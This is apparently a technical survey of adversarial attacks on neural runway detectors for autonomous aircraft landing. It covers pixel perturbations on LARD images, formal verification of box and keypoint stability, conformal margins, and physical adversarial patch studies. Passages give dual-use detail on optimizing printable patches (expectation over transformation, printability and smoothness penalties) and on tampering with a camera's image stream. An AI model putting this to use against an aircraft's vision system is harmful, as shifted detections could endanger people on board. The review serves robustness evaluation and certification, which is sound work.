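| Detector | No attack | Class attack | Box attack | Fabrication | Vanishing |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SSD | 95.1 | 2.6 | 1.6 | 4.3 | 16.0 |
| SLipSSD | 95.4 | 17.2 | 15.4 | 34.8 | 24.4 |
| LipSSD | 94.8 | 22.4 | 20.3 | 45.8 | 47.7 |
| FCOS | 96.5 | 16.0 | 2.2 | 7.5 | 5.2 |
| LipFCOS | 88.8 | 67.1 | 37.4 | 87.7 | 82.4 |

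Both standard detectors fail almost completely. The constraint helps against every attack and barely lowers SSD's score on clean images, but LipSSD still loses about half its score or more under each attack. LipFCOS holds up well against fabrication and vanishing, but scores nearly 8 points lower than FCOS on clean images. The box attack reduces all five detectors to their lowest scores and is the most likely to produce shifted detections, which are the more dangerous failure for a landing system.

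Runways seem to be unusually easy targets. On KITTI, a set of driving images, SSD kept 22.9% under the class attack and 27.5% under the box attack with the same image size and budget, although its clean score there was lower (79.8%). Lébé and colleagues don't test why, but the runway's small size in the image may be part of the reason. From six kilometres away, a 45 m runway is only about 7 pixels wide in a LARD 2.0 image, so a box 3 pixels off to one side counts as wrong.

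The successful fabrication attacks also looked different on the two SSD versions. In the examples, perturbations against the standard detector were mostly formless noise, while those against LipSSD more often followed runway-like shapes, perhaps because the attack had to draw something resembling a runway before the network would detect one. These are only a few examples, and none of the scores is a guarantee, since a stronger attack could lower them. Proving a limit on how far a box can move requires other methods.

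### What the fall in mAP@50 leaves open

Lébé and colleagues don't report how far or in which direction the boxes moved under the box attack, and SSD's score of 1.6% isn't enough to work out the distance. The boxes might have shifted by slightly more than a third of the runway's width, which would put the aircraft about 15 m off to one side if the software took its position from the box. They might also have moved to another part of the image, or their confidence scores might have fallen so low that the detector dropped them.

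The attack treats each image separately and pushes the box in whichever direction raises the error most, which could be left in one image and up in the next. The tracker and filter would probably remove much of an error that keeps changing direction. To steer an aircraft off course, an attack would have to produce a similar error in metres from image to image while the runway grows in view, and none of these experiments tests whether an attack can do this.

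The effect also depends on how the system crops the image. Daedalean's wide crop tolerates a fairly large shift, but Ferreira and colleagues add a margin of only 0.2 times the box's size. If that margin applies to each side, shifting the box by a third of its width cuts off one edge of the runway, including two of the corners that PnP needs, which could disable the system.

*Robust Vision-Based Runway Detection through Conformal Prediction and Conformal mAP* (Zouzou, Andéol and colleagues, 2025) proposes a modified score that accounts for whether a box covers the runway after the box is enlarged by a statistically chosen amount. This score would be a better guide to whether the next network receives a usable crop, but it wouldn't give the position error in metres.

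### Attacks measured by their effect on pose

An earlier study by Li, Angelov and colleagues, *Federated Adversarial Learning for Robust Autonomous Landing Runway Detection* (2024), did measure errors in pose. They used seven attack methods, including FGSM and PGD, on 2,221 synthetic and 103 real LARD images. They focused mainly on federated learning, in which several organizations train a shared network without exchanging their images, and an intruder might tamper with one organization's data. They simulated five such organizations with 2,800 training images each, and trained the network on clean and attacked versions of the same images.

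The network estimates six values: distance along the approach, vertical and sideways path angles, yaw, pitch and roll. Li and colleagues average the errors in all six into one percentage.

| Network | Synthetic images | Real images |
|---|---|---|
| Full method, no attack | 19.5% | 26.3% |
| Full method, attacked | 21.4% | 29.0% |
| Without the three protective components, attacked | 52.5% | 59.1% |

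The full method loses only two or three points under attack. But the team generated the training and test attacks with the same algorithms, so the result doesn't show how the network would handle an unfamiliar attack. They also don't report the unprotected network's error on clean images, so readers can't tell how much of its 52.5% error under attack comes from the attack.

These percentages can't be converted into metres either. If all six values are off by 21.4% when the aircraft is 1 nautical mile out, the distance alone is wrong by about 400 m. But if the roll is off by 128% and the other five values are exact, the average is the same and the calculated position is correct. A small error in an angle near zero can also produce a large percentage error, and on a well-flown approach the sideways angle and the roll are both close to zero.

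*Robust Validation to Geometric Perturbations for Autonomous Pose Estimation* comes closer to what is needed, because it gives the error in metres. The researchers replaced the usual PnP solver with one that supplies gradients, so they could calculate how a change to the image affects the corners and, through them, the estimated position. However, they changed only the camera's roll and the image's contrast, so the experiment resembles turbulence and changing light more than tampering with individual pixels.

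One test on 100 LARD 2.0 images allowed up to 10° of roll either way and moderate changes in contrast. A gradient search produced a median position error of about 500 m. A broader search, which divides the range of possible changes into smaller and smaller regions, produced a median error above 1,000 m within two seconds per image. In a separate test on 1,000 clean images, the median error was about 200 m. A lost runway counts as a 5,000 m error, so the medians under attack may combine lost and shifted detections.

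The gradient search often did worse than trying random values, because it got stuck at settings that were worse for the detector than nearby ones but not the worst overall. This doesn't mean gradient attacks on pixels are weak, because a search that can adjust only roll and contrast has few ways around a poor local solution, while Lébé and colleagues' attacks could adjust three million values.

The failures may also be due more to the training images than to an attack. Within about 2,600 m of the runway, allowing the search to use up to around 15° of roll was enough to produce errors above 1,000 m in 90% of images. Farther out, the limit had to be about 30°. LARD 2.0 includes roll of up to 10° close in and 30° far out, so the network was failing near or beyond the limits of its training data.

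There appears to be no published pixel attack on a runway-corner network that reports the resulting error in metres. *Protection Levels for Vision-Based Pose Estimation* gives some idea of how large that error might be, by calculating the largest position error that faulty image points could cause without failing a consistency check. At 1 km from the runway, this was over 400 m along the runway's direction with four corners, and about 32 m with 20 points. The calculation assumes certain faults and doesn't show that a pixel attack could cause them, but it suggests that using more runway points would make a false position much harder to hide.

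For systems that use segmentation, the closest evidence comes from research on driving. *The Vulnerability of Semantic Segmentation Networks to Adversarial Attacks in Autonomous Driving* (2021) includes street images in which a nearly invisible change badly alters the network's map of the scene. An attacker who reuses one false map can go unnoticed only while the car is still and the view barely changes. The view changes constantly during an approach, so a false runway outline would need to grow at the right rate to stay believable.

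### Whether the changes survive rounding

Lébé and colleagues' budget is extremely small. A colour image of 1,024 × 1,024 pixels contains 3,145,728 values. If the attack spreads an $\ell_2$ change of 1.0 over all of them, the root-mean-square change is

$$\frac{1}{\sqrt{3{,}145{,}728}} \approx 0.00056,$$

or about 0.14 of one level on the usual scale of 0 to 255. For comparison, moving every value by the 8 levels in a typical $\ell_\infty$ budget would give an $\ell_2$ change of about 56.

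Ordinary image files and many cameras store only whole levels, and rounding erases any change smaller than half a level. If the changes followed a bell curve with a typical size of 0.14 levels, only about one value in 2,000 would still differ after rounding. Zhang and colleagues describe the same problem in image classification. In their ImageNet tests, the $\ell_2$ form of PGD did clearly worse at a small budget when the attacked images had to use whole levels.

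An attack can concentrate its budget on part of the image. At 1 nautical mile, the runway's bounding box in a LARD 2.0 image covers about 620 pixels. If the attack used its whole budget there, the typical change would be about 6 levels, easily large enough to remain after rounding. Lébé and colleagues neither report how the changes were distributed nor test rounded images.

An attacker can also plan for rounding. In *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks* (2016), rounding slightly weakened the attacks, and a search that adjusted one pixel at a time restored them in every case. The methods in *Adversarial Images through Stega Glasses* (2020) and *DMS* (2024) choose whole-number values to serve the attack, instead of always rounding to the nearest one. Coarser rounding isn't a dependable defence either. In *Dithering Defense* (2026), reducing images to 20 levels still let adversarial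 changes through to general-purpose image networks.

The published LARD scores therefore apply most directly to an attacker who can write fractional values into the network's input. An attacker limited to whole-number values might need a budget larger than 1.0, but changes several times that size would probably still be hard to see.

### Transfer to an unknown detector

Lébé and colleagues tested each attack on the same detector they used to compute it. There appears to be no published test of whether an attack computed on one runway detector transfers to another.

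Evidence on transfer between other detectors is thin and mixed. Chow and colleagues illustrate transfer with a single photograph of a person on a bicycle, using attacks computed on one SSD detector and tried on three others. The vanishing attack also worked on a higher-resolution SSD but failed on one of the two YOLOv3 detectors. Some attacks transferred with a different effect, such as extra boxes in place of wrong labels. An attacker who wants to shift a runway's detected position in a particular direction can't rely on such transfer.

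A test of whether attacks transfer between runway detectors would be easy to set up, because Bougacha and colleagues have released several trained detectors. Researchers could compute an attack on one and measure the box error on the others, including detectors trained on images from a different renderer.

### Access to the image stream

Even a white-box attacker has to intercept each image, change it and pass it on before the network processes it. On a desktop computer with a 2019 graphics card, Chow and colleagues needed 0.37 seconds to compute a vanishing attack for one image, but a camera like Daedalean's takes a new image every 0.17 seconds. Newer hardware is faster, but aircraft cameras produce much larger images than those in that test.

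An attacker can avoid the delay with a universal perturbation, a single change computed in advance and added to every image. Chow and colleagues computed one in 8 hours and could then apply it in about a thousandth of a second. It was weaker than an attack tailored to each image, cutting the detector's mAP from 72.5% to 20.4%, compared with 0.6% for the tailored attack.

An intruder who can rewrite the image stream has little need for either method. Moving the whole picture 16 pixels sideways would cause the same 15 m error as in the earlier example, if the software took the aircraft's position from the box and its attitude from another sensor. The intruder could also freeze the picture or replay an old approach. The main advantage of an adversarial perturbation is that people can't see it, but a pilot watching Daedalean's display might still notice that the runway outline is in the wrong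 place.

These results also give little evidence about whether a pattern on the ground would work. Someone painting a surface can't adjust every pixel in the camera's image, so a detector that fails on LARD's altered images might be unaffected by paint. But paint can change the brightness of the small area it covers by a hundred levels or more, far beyond anything in Lébé and colleagues' tests, so a detector that withstands tiny pixel changes might still fail when the ground is painted.

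## Mathematical proofs of how far a small image change can move a detection

If an attack on a detector fails, a better attack might still succeed. Formal verification tries to rule that out. It takes a network and a whole set of possible inputs, and attempts to prove that every input in the set gives an acceptable output. For a runway detector $D$, the set is often every image $x'$ within a small perturbation budget $\varepsilon$ of an original image $x$, and the statement to prove is

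$$\mathrm{IoU}\big(D(x'),\, b\big) \ge t \quad \text{for all } x' \text{ with } \lVert x' - x \rVert_\infty \le \varepsilon$$

Here $b$ is the runway's true box and $t$ is a cut-off, usually 0.5. A successful proof covers every attack within the budget, including attacks nobody has invented yet, and it holds even if the attacker knows everything about the network.

### Bounding every possible output

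The set contains too many images to test one by one, so a verifier (the software that attempts the proof) calculates with ranges. The simplest method, interval bound propagation, gives each pixel a lowest and highest value and works out the lowest and highest value of each neuron, layer by layer. The last layer gives a range for each edge of the box.

These ranges are never too narrow, but they can be much too wide. Suppose a pixel lies between 0.4 and 0.6, two neurons copy it, and a third subtracts one copy from the other. The true answer is always 0, but interval arithmetic gives −0.2 to 0.2 because it treats the two copies as independent. This extra width accumulates over many layers. A slower method called CROWN gives tighter ranges by bounding each neuron with formulas in the original pixel values, which lets many shared terms cancel.

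If the final range includes unacceptable boxes, the proof fails. Some image in the set may produce such a box, or the range may just be too wide. A failed proof therefore doesn't show that an attack exists. Showing that requires a counterexample, which is an image in the set that produces an unacceptable box.

If a first attempt at a proof fails, some verifiers split the problem into smaller cases, tighten the bounds in each, and search for counterexamples. With unlimited time they would settle every question, but the number of cases can grow exponentially, so researchers set a time limit and some questions stay undecided.

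### Proofs for a small box detector

Working at Airbus and the French aerospace laboratory ONERA, Cohen, Ducoffe and colleagues (2024) applied this approach to runway boxes in *Verification for Object Detection*. A conference version, *VerifIoU*, followed in 2025. Existing software first calculates a range for each of the box's four edges. The team's own method then finds the lowest IoU of any box within those ranges.

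IoU falls as an edge moves away from its true position, so the worst box has every edge at one end of its range, which leaves only 16 boxes to check. If a true box is 100 pixels wide and 40 high, and each predicted edge could be up to 5 pixels off, the worst box has all four edges 5 pixels too far in. It covers 90 × 30 of the 100 × 40 pixels and has an IoU of 0.675. Ordinary interval arithmetic gives a lower bound of only 0.40, because it combines the smallest possible overlap with the largest possible box, and no single box has both.

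The network is small, with three convolutional and three fully connected layers. It always returns one box and no confidence score, so the proofs cover shifted detections but not lost ones. The test images were 40 synthetic views of Reykjavík's domestic airport from 0.33 to 1.08 nautical miles away, at 256 × 256 pixels. The table shows the percentage of boxes with a proved IoU of at least 0.5 when every pixel value can change independently by up to the noise level. CROWN-IBP is a faster combination of CROWN and interval propagation.

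| Method for the edges | Method for the IoU | Noise 0.0004 | Noise 0.0006 | Noise 0.0008 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CROWN-IBP | Interval arithmetic | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| CROWN | Interval arithmetic | 25.0 | 2.8 | 0 |
| CROWN-IBP | Exact worst case | 8.3 | 0 | 0 |
| CROWN | Exact worst case | 97.2 | 75.0 | 27.8 |

The last row's percentages match 35, 27 and 10 images out of 36, so the team may have left four images out of this test.

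All four rows use the same network. At a noise level of 0.0004, the share of stable boxes ranges from 0 to 97.2% depending only on how the verifier does its calculations. The drop to 27.8% in the last row may also come partly from the verifier's bounds, which loosen as the noise grows. Cohen and colleagues report no search for counterexamples, so it is unknown how many of the unproved boxes an attacker could actually move.

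Even the successful proofs cover only very small changes. If pixel values run from 0 to 1, noise of 0.0008 is about a fifth of one brightness level, and rounding to whole levels would erase it. The cut-off is also loose. In the earlier example at 1 nautical mile, a box with an IoU of 0.5 could cause a height error twice the strict Category I alert limit.

Cohen and colleagues also computed bounds for images along a landing approach, with brightness changes of up to 0.002. The bounds were worst far from the runway. In one distant image the guaranteed IoU was only 0.34, the lowest value the verifier could not rule out, though no box that bad was observed. Their summary of the main test lists every box as proved at this brightness level, so that test probably did not include the distant image.

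Runway size could explain much of the effect. The true boxes in the main test covered 70 to 706 pixels. If all four edges of a predicted box are one pixel too far in, its IoU is 0.57 for a 10 × 7 true box and 0.85 for a 32 × 22 one.

### Proofs for keypoints

In *Verification of Semantic Key Point Detection for Aircraft Pose Estimation*, Kouvaros, Leofante and colleagues (2023) studied a Boeing prototype that finds 16 keypoints on the runway: its four corners, four points on the threshold marking and eight on the touchdown markings. The software shrinks a 4,000 × 3,096 image to 112 × 112 grey pixels. A 75-layer network with about two million weights then produces a map for each keypoint, and the location of the highest value in the map gives the keypoint's position. PnP turns the 16 positions into a pose.

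The team required each of the 16 keypoints to stay on exactly the same pixel. They gave the verifier 20 random images and up to three hours for each problem.

| Change to the image | Size | Proved | Counterexample | Undecided |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Noise | 10⁻¹³ | 20 | 0 | 0 |
| Noise | 10⁻⁸ | 20 | 0 | 0 |
| Noise | 10⁻³ | 0 | 8 | 12 |
| Brightness | 0.00005 | 20 | 0 | 0 |
| Brightness | 0.0005 | 18 | 2 | 0 |
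| Brightness | 0.05 | 16 | 4 | 0 |
| Contrast | 0.005 | 20 | 0 | 0 |
| Contrast | 0.05 | 18 | 2 | 0 |

The verifier settled every brightness and contrast problem. A brightness change adds the same amount to every pixel, so the verifier searches over one variable, compared with 12,544 for noise on this image.

The counterexamples are real failures, and people often can't tell them from the original images. Kouvaros and colleagues don't report how far the keypoints moved or how the pose changed, though even one pixel may matter at this resolution. If the camera had a 60° field of view and the software didn't crop the image first, a pixel would cover about 19 m at 1 nautical mile. But PnP would reduce the effect of an error in one keypoint because it also uses the other 15.

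### Weaker keypoints or looser proofs?

Cohen and colleagues compared the two sets of results to estimate how large an image change a complete landing system could withstand. The table shows the largest change at which a given share of the proofs succeeded for each stage.

| Change | Share proved | Box stage | Keypoint stage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Noise | 100% | 0.0002 | 0.00000001 |
| Brightness | 100% | 0.002 | 0.00005 |
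| Brightness | 90% | 0.005 | 0.0005 |
| Brightness | 80% | 0.006 | 0.05 |
| Contrast | 100% | 0.005 | 0.005 |
| Contrast | 90% | 0.006 | 0.05 |

The true noise limit for the keypoint stage could lie anywhere between 10⁻⁸ and 10⁻³, because Kouvaros and colleagues tested nothing in between. It could even equal the box stage's 0.0002, so the 20,000-fold gap in the first row may not reflect a real difference in robustness. For a mid-grey pixel, a change of 10⁻⁸ is too small to represent in the 32-bit numbers most networks use. At 0.001, neither stage has any proofs. The keypoint stage has eight known failures there, and nobody has reported a search for failures in the box stage.

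The evidence doesn't show that keypoints are the weaker stage. The factor of 20,000 comes mostly from the noise levels the researchers chose. The brightness results are better evidence that keypoints are more sensitive, since two of the 20 keypoint images fail at 0.0005 and all the boxes are provably stable at 0.002. However, a keypoint fails if it moves one pixel, while a box can move by a third of its width and still pass. The contrast results also suggest that keypoints are no more sensitive, with equal figures at 100% and a higher figure for keypoints at 90%. The networks, image sets and verifiers differ too.

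Cohen and colleagues take the smaller of the two limits as the limit for the whole system and call this combination naive. The second network receives a crop that depends on the first network's box, so a proof for the whole system would have to cover every crop the first network might produce.

A fair comparison would give both stages the same tolerance in metres. *Certifying Robustness of Learning-Based Keypoint Detection and Pose Estimation Methods* (2024) shows how to do this for keypoints. The method divides the largest acceptable pose error among the keypoints and proves that each one stays within its share. Because it sets the shares independently, it can reject a network whose pose would be accurate enough. The shares would also depend on the rest of the aircraft's equipment. In *Protection Levels for Vision-Based Pose Estimation*, the bounds on undetected position error were about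 ten times larger when the calculation also had to solve for the camera's orientation.

### Larger detectors

Until recently, proofs covered only simplified detectors. In *Towards Certified Object Detectors* (2025), Nirala and Sarkar used interval bounds for runway detection without splitting the problem into cases. Brückner, Mercado and colleagues, in *IoUCert* (2026), call that paper's test networks toy models. They verified versions of SSD (11.3 million weights) and YOLOv3-tiny (8.7 million) trained on LARD. These detectors output a box's centre, width and height relative to preset boxes. *IoUCert* bounds the IoU directly from those numbers, because converting them to box edges first would loosen the bounds.

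The team tested each detector on 50 images that it handled correctly before any change. With brightness changes of up to 0.1, they proved 40 SSD images and all 50 YOLOv3-tiny images stable at 128 × 128 pixels. With changes of up to 0.3, the numbers fell to 9 and 42, and the verifier found a counterexample for every remaining image. One YOLOv3 counterexample cut the IoU from 0.89 to 0.11. If only a sideways shift caused that, the box would be off by 80% of its width, or 36 m on a 45 m runway.

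The experiments also show how much a proof depends on the network's design. Detectors contain pooling layers, which shrink the image by combining neighbouring values. The usual type keeps the largest value, which is hard to bound, so Brückner and colleagues used averages instead. They trained a YOLOv3-tiny of each type at 64 × 64 pixels, and the two had nearly equal mAP@50 (86.6% with averages and 86.9% with maximums). For contrast changes of up to 0.5, the verifier proved 49 of 50 images stable with averages but none with maximums, where 49 were still undecided after half an hour each. It found one counterexample for each network, so the undecided cases do not show that the network using maximums is easier to attack.

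These tests cover brightness, contrast and motion blur, but none covers an attacker who changes pixels individually. Each proof applies only to changes around one starting image. Checking YOLOv3-tiny against a brightness change of 0.5 took almost ten minutes on average for each 128 × 128 pixel image, and a five-minute approach at six images a second produces 1,800 images. Verification this slow can support a design before certification, but it can't check each image during flight.

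### Guarantees that allow exceptions

In *Certifying the Full YOLO Pipeline*, Liu, Chi and colleagues (2026) report that even basic bounds for a full-size YOLO network with 640 × 640 inputs could need more than 5,000 GB of memory. They instead estimate the range of outputs from random samples, then check the step that removes overlapping boxes, which the runway proofs leave out. With 37,000 noisy copies of an image, they can be 98% confident that random noise would make an object disappear at most 2% of the time.

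Liu and colleagues tested the method on everyday photographs, with noise of one or two brightness levels. For YOLO11x at one level, 98.9% of the detections that the method certified also survived a million random changes. Brückner and colleagues call the certificates unsound, and they are unsound as worst-case guarantees, because an attacker doesn't choose noise at random. The harmful image can be in the 2%, or be so rare that random sampling would practically never find it. Liu and colleagues acknowledge that the guarantee depends on an assumed distribution of noise.

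*Detection as Regression* (2020) presents an older method that bounds the worst-case IoU of large detectors. The method runs a detector on many noisy copies of an image and takes the median of each box coordinate. The guarantee applies to this median box, so a landing system would have to run its detector many times per image to benefit from it.

Zouzou and colleagues used conformal prediction, which does not require a perturbation budget. They measured how far YOLOv5 and YOLOv6 misplaced each edge of the runway box on calibration images, then enlarged new boxes by a margin based on those errors. They aimed to contain the whole runway in at least 70% of images and achieved 73.9% to 77.1%, with average margins of 7 to 12 pixels per side. Without the margins, the two detectors scored 97% and 98% on ordinary mAP but only about 1% on the stricter score that also requires the box to contain the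 whole runway.

This guarantee assumes that new images resemble the calibration images, and an attacker can break that assumption. The sides of the enlarged boxes were 11% to 16% longer on average. If an attack moved a box sideways by a third of its width, enlarging it by 16% around its centre would still leave out about a quarter of the runway's width.

The method is also far from meeting aviation's required failure rates on normal images. Because it must cover four edges, it needs at least $4/\alpha - 1$ calibration images for a failure rate of $\alpha$. The Category I integrity figure is one in five million for a whole approach. Matching that rate for a single image would take about 20 million calibration images.

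### Why small-noise proofs say little about patches

If a painted patch alters a pixel by 100 brightness levels, the change is about 500 times the largest noise level in the Cohen table above. The proof therefore does not cover the painted scene.

The closest runway evidence is a further test by Kouvaros and colleagues that let only pixels near the keypoints change. With noise of 0.01, the verifier proved every image stable when the altered areas had size 2, and none when they had size 64. Confining the change helps, since noise of 0.001 over the whole image had produced eight counterexamples. But 0.01 is only about 2.5 brightness levels, and areas of size 64 around 16 keypoints would cover much of a 112 × 112 image.

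A proof against patches would have to cover every combination of pixel values in the patch, from black to full brightness, at every place the patch might appear. Each pixel's starting range would be more than 600 times wider than at noise 0.0008, where the tightest method already failed on most boxes. Proving stability for one known pattern under changing brightness would be much easier, because only one number varies, but the proof would not cover other patterns an attacker could paint.

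## Tests of printed and painted adversarial patches

There appears to be no published test of a printed or painted adversarial patch against a runway detector, either at an airport or in a simulator. Li et al. and Lébé et al. attacked LARD images by changing pixels, and none of the follow-up studies that Bougacha et al. list for the dataset includes a patch test.

The closest simulator experiment is in *Formal Analysis and Redesign of a Neural Network-Based Aircraft Taxiing System* (2020), which examines TaxiNet, a network supplied by Boeing that estimates a taxiing aircraft's position on the runway from a wing-mounted camera. The researchers added a tyre mark to the runway in the X-Plane flight simulator and varied its position and appearance. The mark had a negligible effect, so they dropped it from later experiments. They had not optimized it to mislead the network, however, so the result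 is weak evidence about adversarial patches. Stronger evidence comes from other tasks, mostly detecting cars in aerial images.

### Preparing a patch for the camera

A patch has to work in images the attacker has never seen, after a printer has changed its colours and a camera has blurred its details. The usual method, expectation over transformation (EOT), pastes the patch into many photographs at random sizes, angles and brightness levels, runs the detector on each, and adjusts the patch to lower the detector's average confidence. *A Survey on Physical Adversarial Attack in Computer Vision* (Wang, Yao and colleagues, 2022) lists typical ranges for these changes, such as 0.25 to 1.25 times the original size. That is a factor of five, whereas an object at the runway threshold grows in the image by a factor of 21 during an approach from 6,000 m to 280 m.

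Two penalties help the patch survive printing and photography. Du, Chen and colleagues (2021), in *Physical Adversarial Attacks on an Aerial Imagery Object Detector*, minimized

$$L(P) = s_{\max}(P) + \delta\,\mathrm{NPS}(P) + \gamma\,\mathrm{TV}(P)$$

over many simulated views of the patch $P$. Here $s_{\max}$ is the highest objectness score in the image, where objectness is the detector's confidence that an object is present. The non-printability score, NPS, adds up how far each pixel's colour is from the nearest colour a printer can produce. Total variation, TV, adds up the differences between neighbouring pixels, so it penalizes fine detail. The weights $\delta$ and $\gamma$ set how much each penalty counts.

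Moderate smoothing can make a patch more effective. Woo and Lee (2026) tested this digitally in *Digital-to-Physical Transfer of Adversarial Patches for Aerial Vehicle Detection*. A patch computed without the smoothness penalty lowered objectness by 33%, while one computed with a moderate penalty lowered it by about 80%. With a very strong penalty, the patch became almost a single colour and lowered objectness by 47%.

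A printer's limited colours may not be much of an obstacle to adversarial patches. In *Printability-Constrained Adversarial Decals for Near-Nadir Aerial Perception*, Shrestha, Mahima and Perera (2026) printed and scanned a chart of 216 colours to measure what their printer could produce. They compared a patch limited to those colours with one that used an evenly spaced set. The printable patch did better against three of six standard segmentation networks and worse against two of four detectors.

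### Cars filmed from above

Du and colleagues ran one of the first tests of printed patches with an overhead camera. They trained YOLOv3 to find cars in aerial photographs, then printed patches about 1.2 m by 0.8 m for car roofs and 3.2 m strips to lay around a car. They filmed three cars from a building at a height of 40 m and from a drone at 60 m, collecting 7,351 frames with and without patches. The table shows how much the average objectness score fell.

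| Patch and place | Computed patch, pasted into images | Random pattern, pasted into images | Computed patch, printed |
|---|---|---|---|
| On the roof, side street | 71% | 29% | 66% to 80% |
| Around the car, side street | 81% | 22% | 25% to 57% |
| On the roof, car park | 88% | 51% | 25% to 79% |

Woo and Lee compare new digital results with physical results taken from Du and colleagues. In the new digital tests, strips around the car again worked better than a roof patch (86% against 73%), but in the physical tests the roof patch worked better.

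Woo and Lee's explanation is that a roof patch moves with the car and stays in view, while strips on the ground depend on their exact position relative to the car, so small placement errors or a new viewpoint can disrupt their effect. They didn't test this separately. A pattern painted near a runway would also lie on the ground, but the runway never moves, so the pattern's position relative to it would stay fixed, though the changing viewpoint would still be a problem.

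Covering the car with any pattern produces part of the measured effect. In Woo and Lee's digital tests, the detector's mAP was 56.2% without patches, 20.0% with random patterns on the roofs and 6.0% with computed patches. Random patterns alone therefore produced 72% of the fall, although Woo and Lee attribute the fall mainly to the computed design. Their explanation fits the results better for strips along two sides of the car, where random patterns produced 37% of the fall.

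Du and colleagues didn't film a printed random pattern for comparison. In the car park, two of the three printed patches lowered objectness by less than a random pattern had in the digital test. Those two results are therefore poor evidence that the computed design kept its effect when printed.

The choice of score can reverse a conclusion about which patches are stronger. Woo and Lee computed some patches with simulated rain, fog and snow, and concluded that this didn't help because these patches reduced objectness less than those computed without weather (54% against 73% for the roof patch). But the patches computed with weather produced a lower mAP in all six comparisons in the same table, so they were stronger by that measure.

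These scores also don't show whether a patch moved the detector's boxes. A lower objectness score can make a detector miss an object, so the car tests are mainly evidence about missed detections rather than shifted ones, which are more dangerous.

### Distance and viewing angle

Other early tests gave conflicting results about how well patches work from the air. In *Benchmarking Adversarial Patch Against Aerial Detection*, Lian, Mei and colleagues (2022) attacked detectors that find parked aircraft in aerial images. Their patches lowered average precision by up to 87.86% in white-box tests and 85.48% in black-box tests, and some worked when placed beside the aircraft. Their physical trials used scaled-down scenes.

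In *Empirical Evaluation of Physical Adversarial Patch Attacks Against Overhead Object Detection Models* (2022), Hartnett, Zhang and colleagues tested printed patches in a full-size scene and found them "entirely ineffective". A drone filmed a Jeep driving around a desert property in California, mostly from 400 feet (122 m), and the team ran four versions of a common detector on the footage. Glare and dust altered the patches' appearance. The team cautions that it didn't explore the possible settings systematically and that some of its evaluation was qualitative.

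The results may differ from those of Du and colleagues because Hartnett and colleagues filmed from two to three times the height and computed their patches on images from other places, while Du and colleagues used hundreds of photographs of the same street and car park. An attacker targeting one runway could also know the site, but the distances would be much greater than in either study.

Shrestha and colleagues measured in simulation how distance and angle affect an attack on a segmentation network, using a patch on a vehicle's roof. The attack succeeded in 28.9% of cases when the camera was within 10° of straight overhead, in 4.0% at 40° to 50°, and in none of the 80 cases at 60° to 70°. With the camera nearly overhead, success fell from 69.1% at heights of 19 to 30 m to 3.6% at 50 to 63 m. A camera on a 3° approach path views the ground at 87° from the vertical, far outside the tested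 range, so the results apply better to drones descending onto landing pads.

The team then printed the patch, put it on two die-cast model cars and photographed them. The attack never succeeded in the 21 pairs of photographs that matched the simulated heights. With so few pairs, the true success rate could be as high as 13.3% (at 95% confidence), so the test doesn't rule out the 12.1% that the simulation predicted. One attack succeeded at closer range.

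Shrestha and colleagues compared every patch result with the result for an object of the same size. Against four detectors, the patch did at most 2.6 percentage points better than this control. Between half and nine tenths of its apparent success came from having any object on the roof. A runway test would need the same kind of control, such as plain paint of the same size.

A patch's effect also depends on how many situations it has to cover. On 24 simulated images, a printable patch computed for a single image erased 26% of the vehicle's pixels outside the patch. A patch that had to work for every vehicle and height erased only 3%. An attack on one runway would fall between these cases, because the runway stays the same while the distance and light change. If the effect stayed within the painted area, the segmented runway might have a hole but a mostly correct outline.

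### Making physical tests reliable

Pasting a patch into existing images, as researchers could easily do with LARD, can give misleading results. In *AdvScene*, Yuan and Zhang (2026) attached printed patches to seven objects, including road signs and a laptop, and photographed each from about 300 positions. They also predicted the results by warping the patch to fit the view and pasting it into a clean image. From less than 1 m away and more than 45° to the side, the predicted success rate was 59.85%, but the real patch succeeded in 0.19% of photographs.

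Even at angles beyond 45°, the patch succeeded in 66.89% of photographs taken from 1 to 3 m away. Beyond 3 m, success dropped to between 20% and 25%. Yuan and Zhang's own method, which builds a three-dimensional model of the scene from photographs, came much closer to the real results at short range. Beyond 3 m it overestimated success by 15 to 17 percentage points, so it would need further checks before anyone relied on it for distances of a kilometre or more.

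Physical tests are hard to repeat exactly. To address this, Bagley, Meakin and colleagues (2025), in *Robust Physical Adversarial Patches Using Dynamically Optimized Clusters*, tested attacks on person detectors by showing patches on a screen next to life-size cardboard figures. The screen controls each patch's position, size and orientation, and the figures always hold the same pose. The team used this set-up to test patches made of larger blocks of colour, which keep their structure when they appear smaller, whereas fine patterns blend together. The patches with larger blocks kept their advantage in the physical tests.

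Researchers could use a similar set-up for runways by pointing a real camera at a screen that shows a simulated approach with a pattern on the ground. They could then measure the resulting position error without painting the pattern at an airport. This would test the effects of the lens, exposure and image rescaling, but not those of real paint, glare or haze.

### Fixed patterns seen from moving vehicles

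Driving research is closer to the geometry of a landing, because a car's camera also sees the road at a shallow angle. *Attacking Autonomous Driving Agents with Adversarial Machine Learning* (2025) tested patches on a road in the CARLA driving simulator. A patch computed to allow for the lighting made several driving systems stop the car, but one computed without that step failed, as did random noise. *A Taxonomy of System-Level Attacks on Deep Learning Models in Autonomous Vehicles* (2024) also lists an attack by Sato and colleagues on automated lane centring, from the paper *Dirty Road Can Attack*.

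A camera 1.5 m above the road sees the surface at 3° about 29 m ahead. An aircraft's camera 1 nautical mile from the runway threshold sees it at the same angle, but from roughly 65 times as far away. The shallow angle alone therefore doesn't stop a ground pattern from working, but each pixel of the aircraft's image covers much more ground.

Nemcovsky, Jacoby and colleagues (2022), in *Physical Passive Patch Adversarial Attacks on Visual Odometry Systems*, attacked visual odometry, which estimates a vehicle's movement from successive images. *Kidnapping Deep Learning-based Multirotors using Optimized Flying Adversarial Patches* (2023) reports that their patches stayed in fixed positions and severely distorted the estimated distance travelled, both in simulation and in real tests. A stationary pattern can therefore affect a position estimate over a sequence of images. But visual odometry adds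 up small movements, so its errors can accumulate, while a runway-based system compares each image with a known runway.

### The view from a 3° path

The earlier standard example, with a focal length of 2,000 pixels and an aircraft 1 nautical mile out, shows how little of a flat pattern the camera sees. If a square painted where the approach path meets the ground appears $w$ pixels wide, its height in pixels is

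$$v \approx w \tan 3^\circ \approx \frac{w}{19}.$$

In this example, a 10 m square is about 11 pixels wide but only 0.6 pixels tall. At best, the camera records it as a line one pixel high, with the surrounding ground contributing over 40% of the colour. All detail along the direction of flight merges into a single value.

Each pixel at that point covers 0.93 m across the runway and about 18 m along it. Shrestha and colleagues' 2 m patch spanned about 36 pixels each way at its design height. To span as many in this example, a pattern would have to be 33 m wide and nearly 1 km long.

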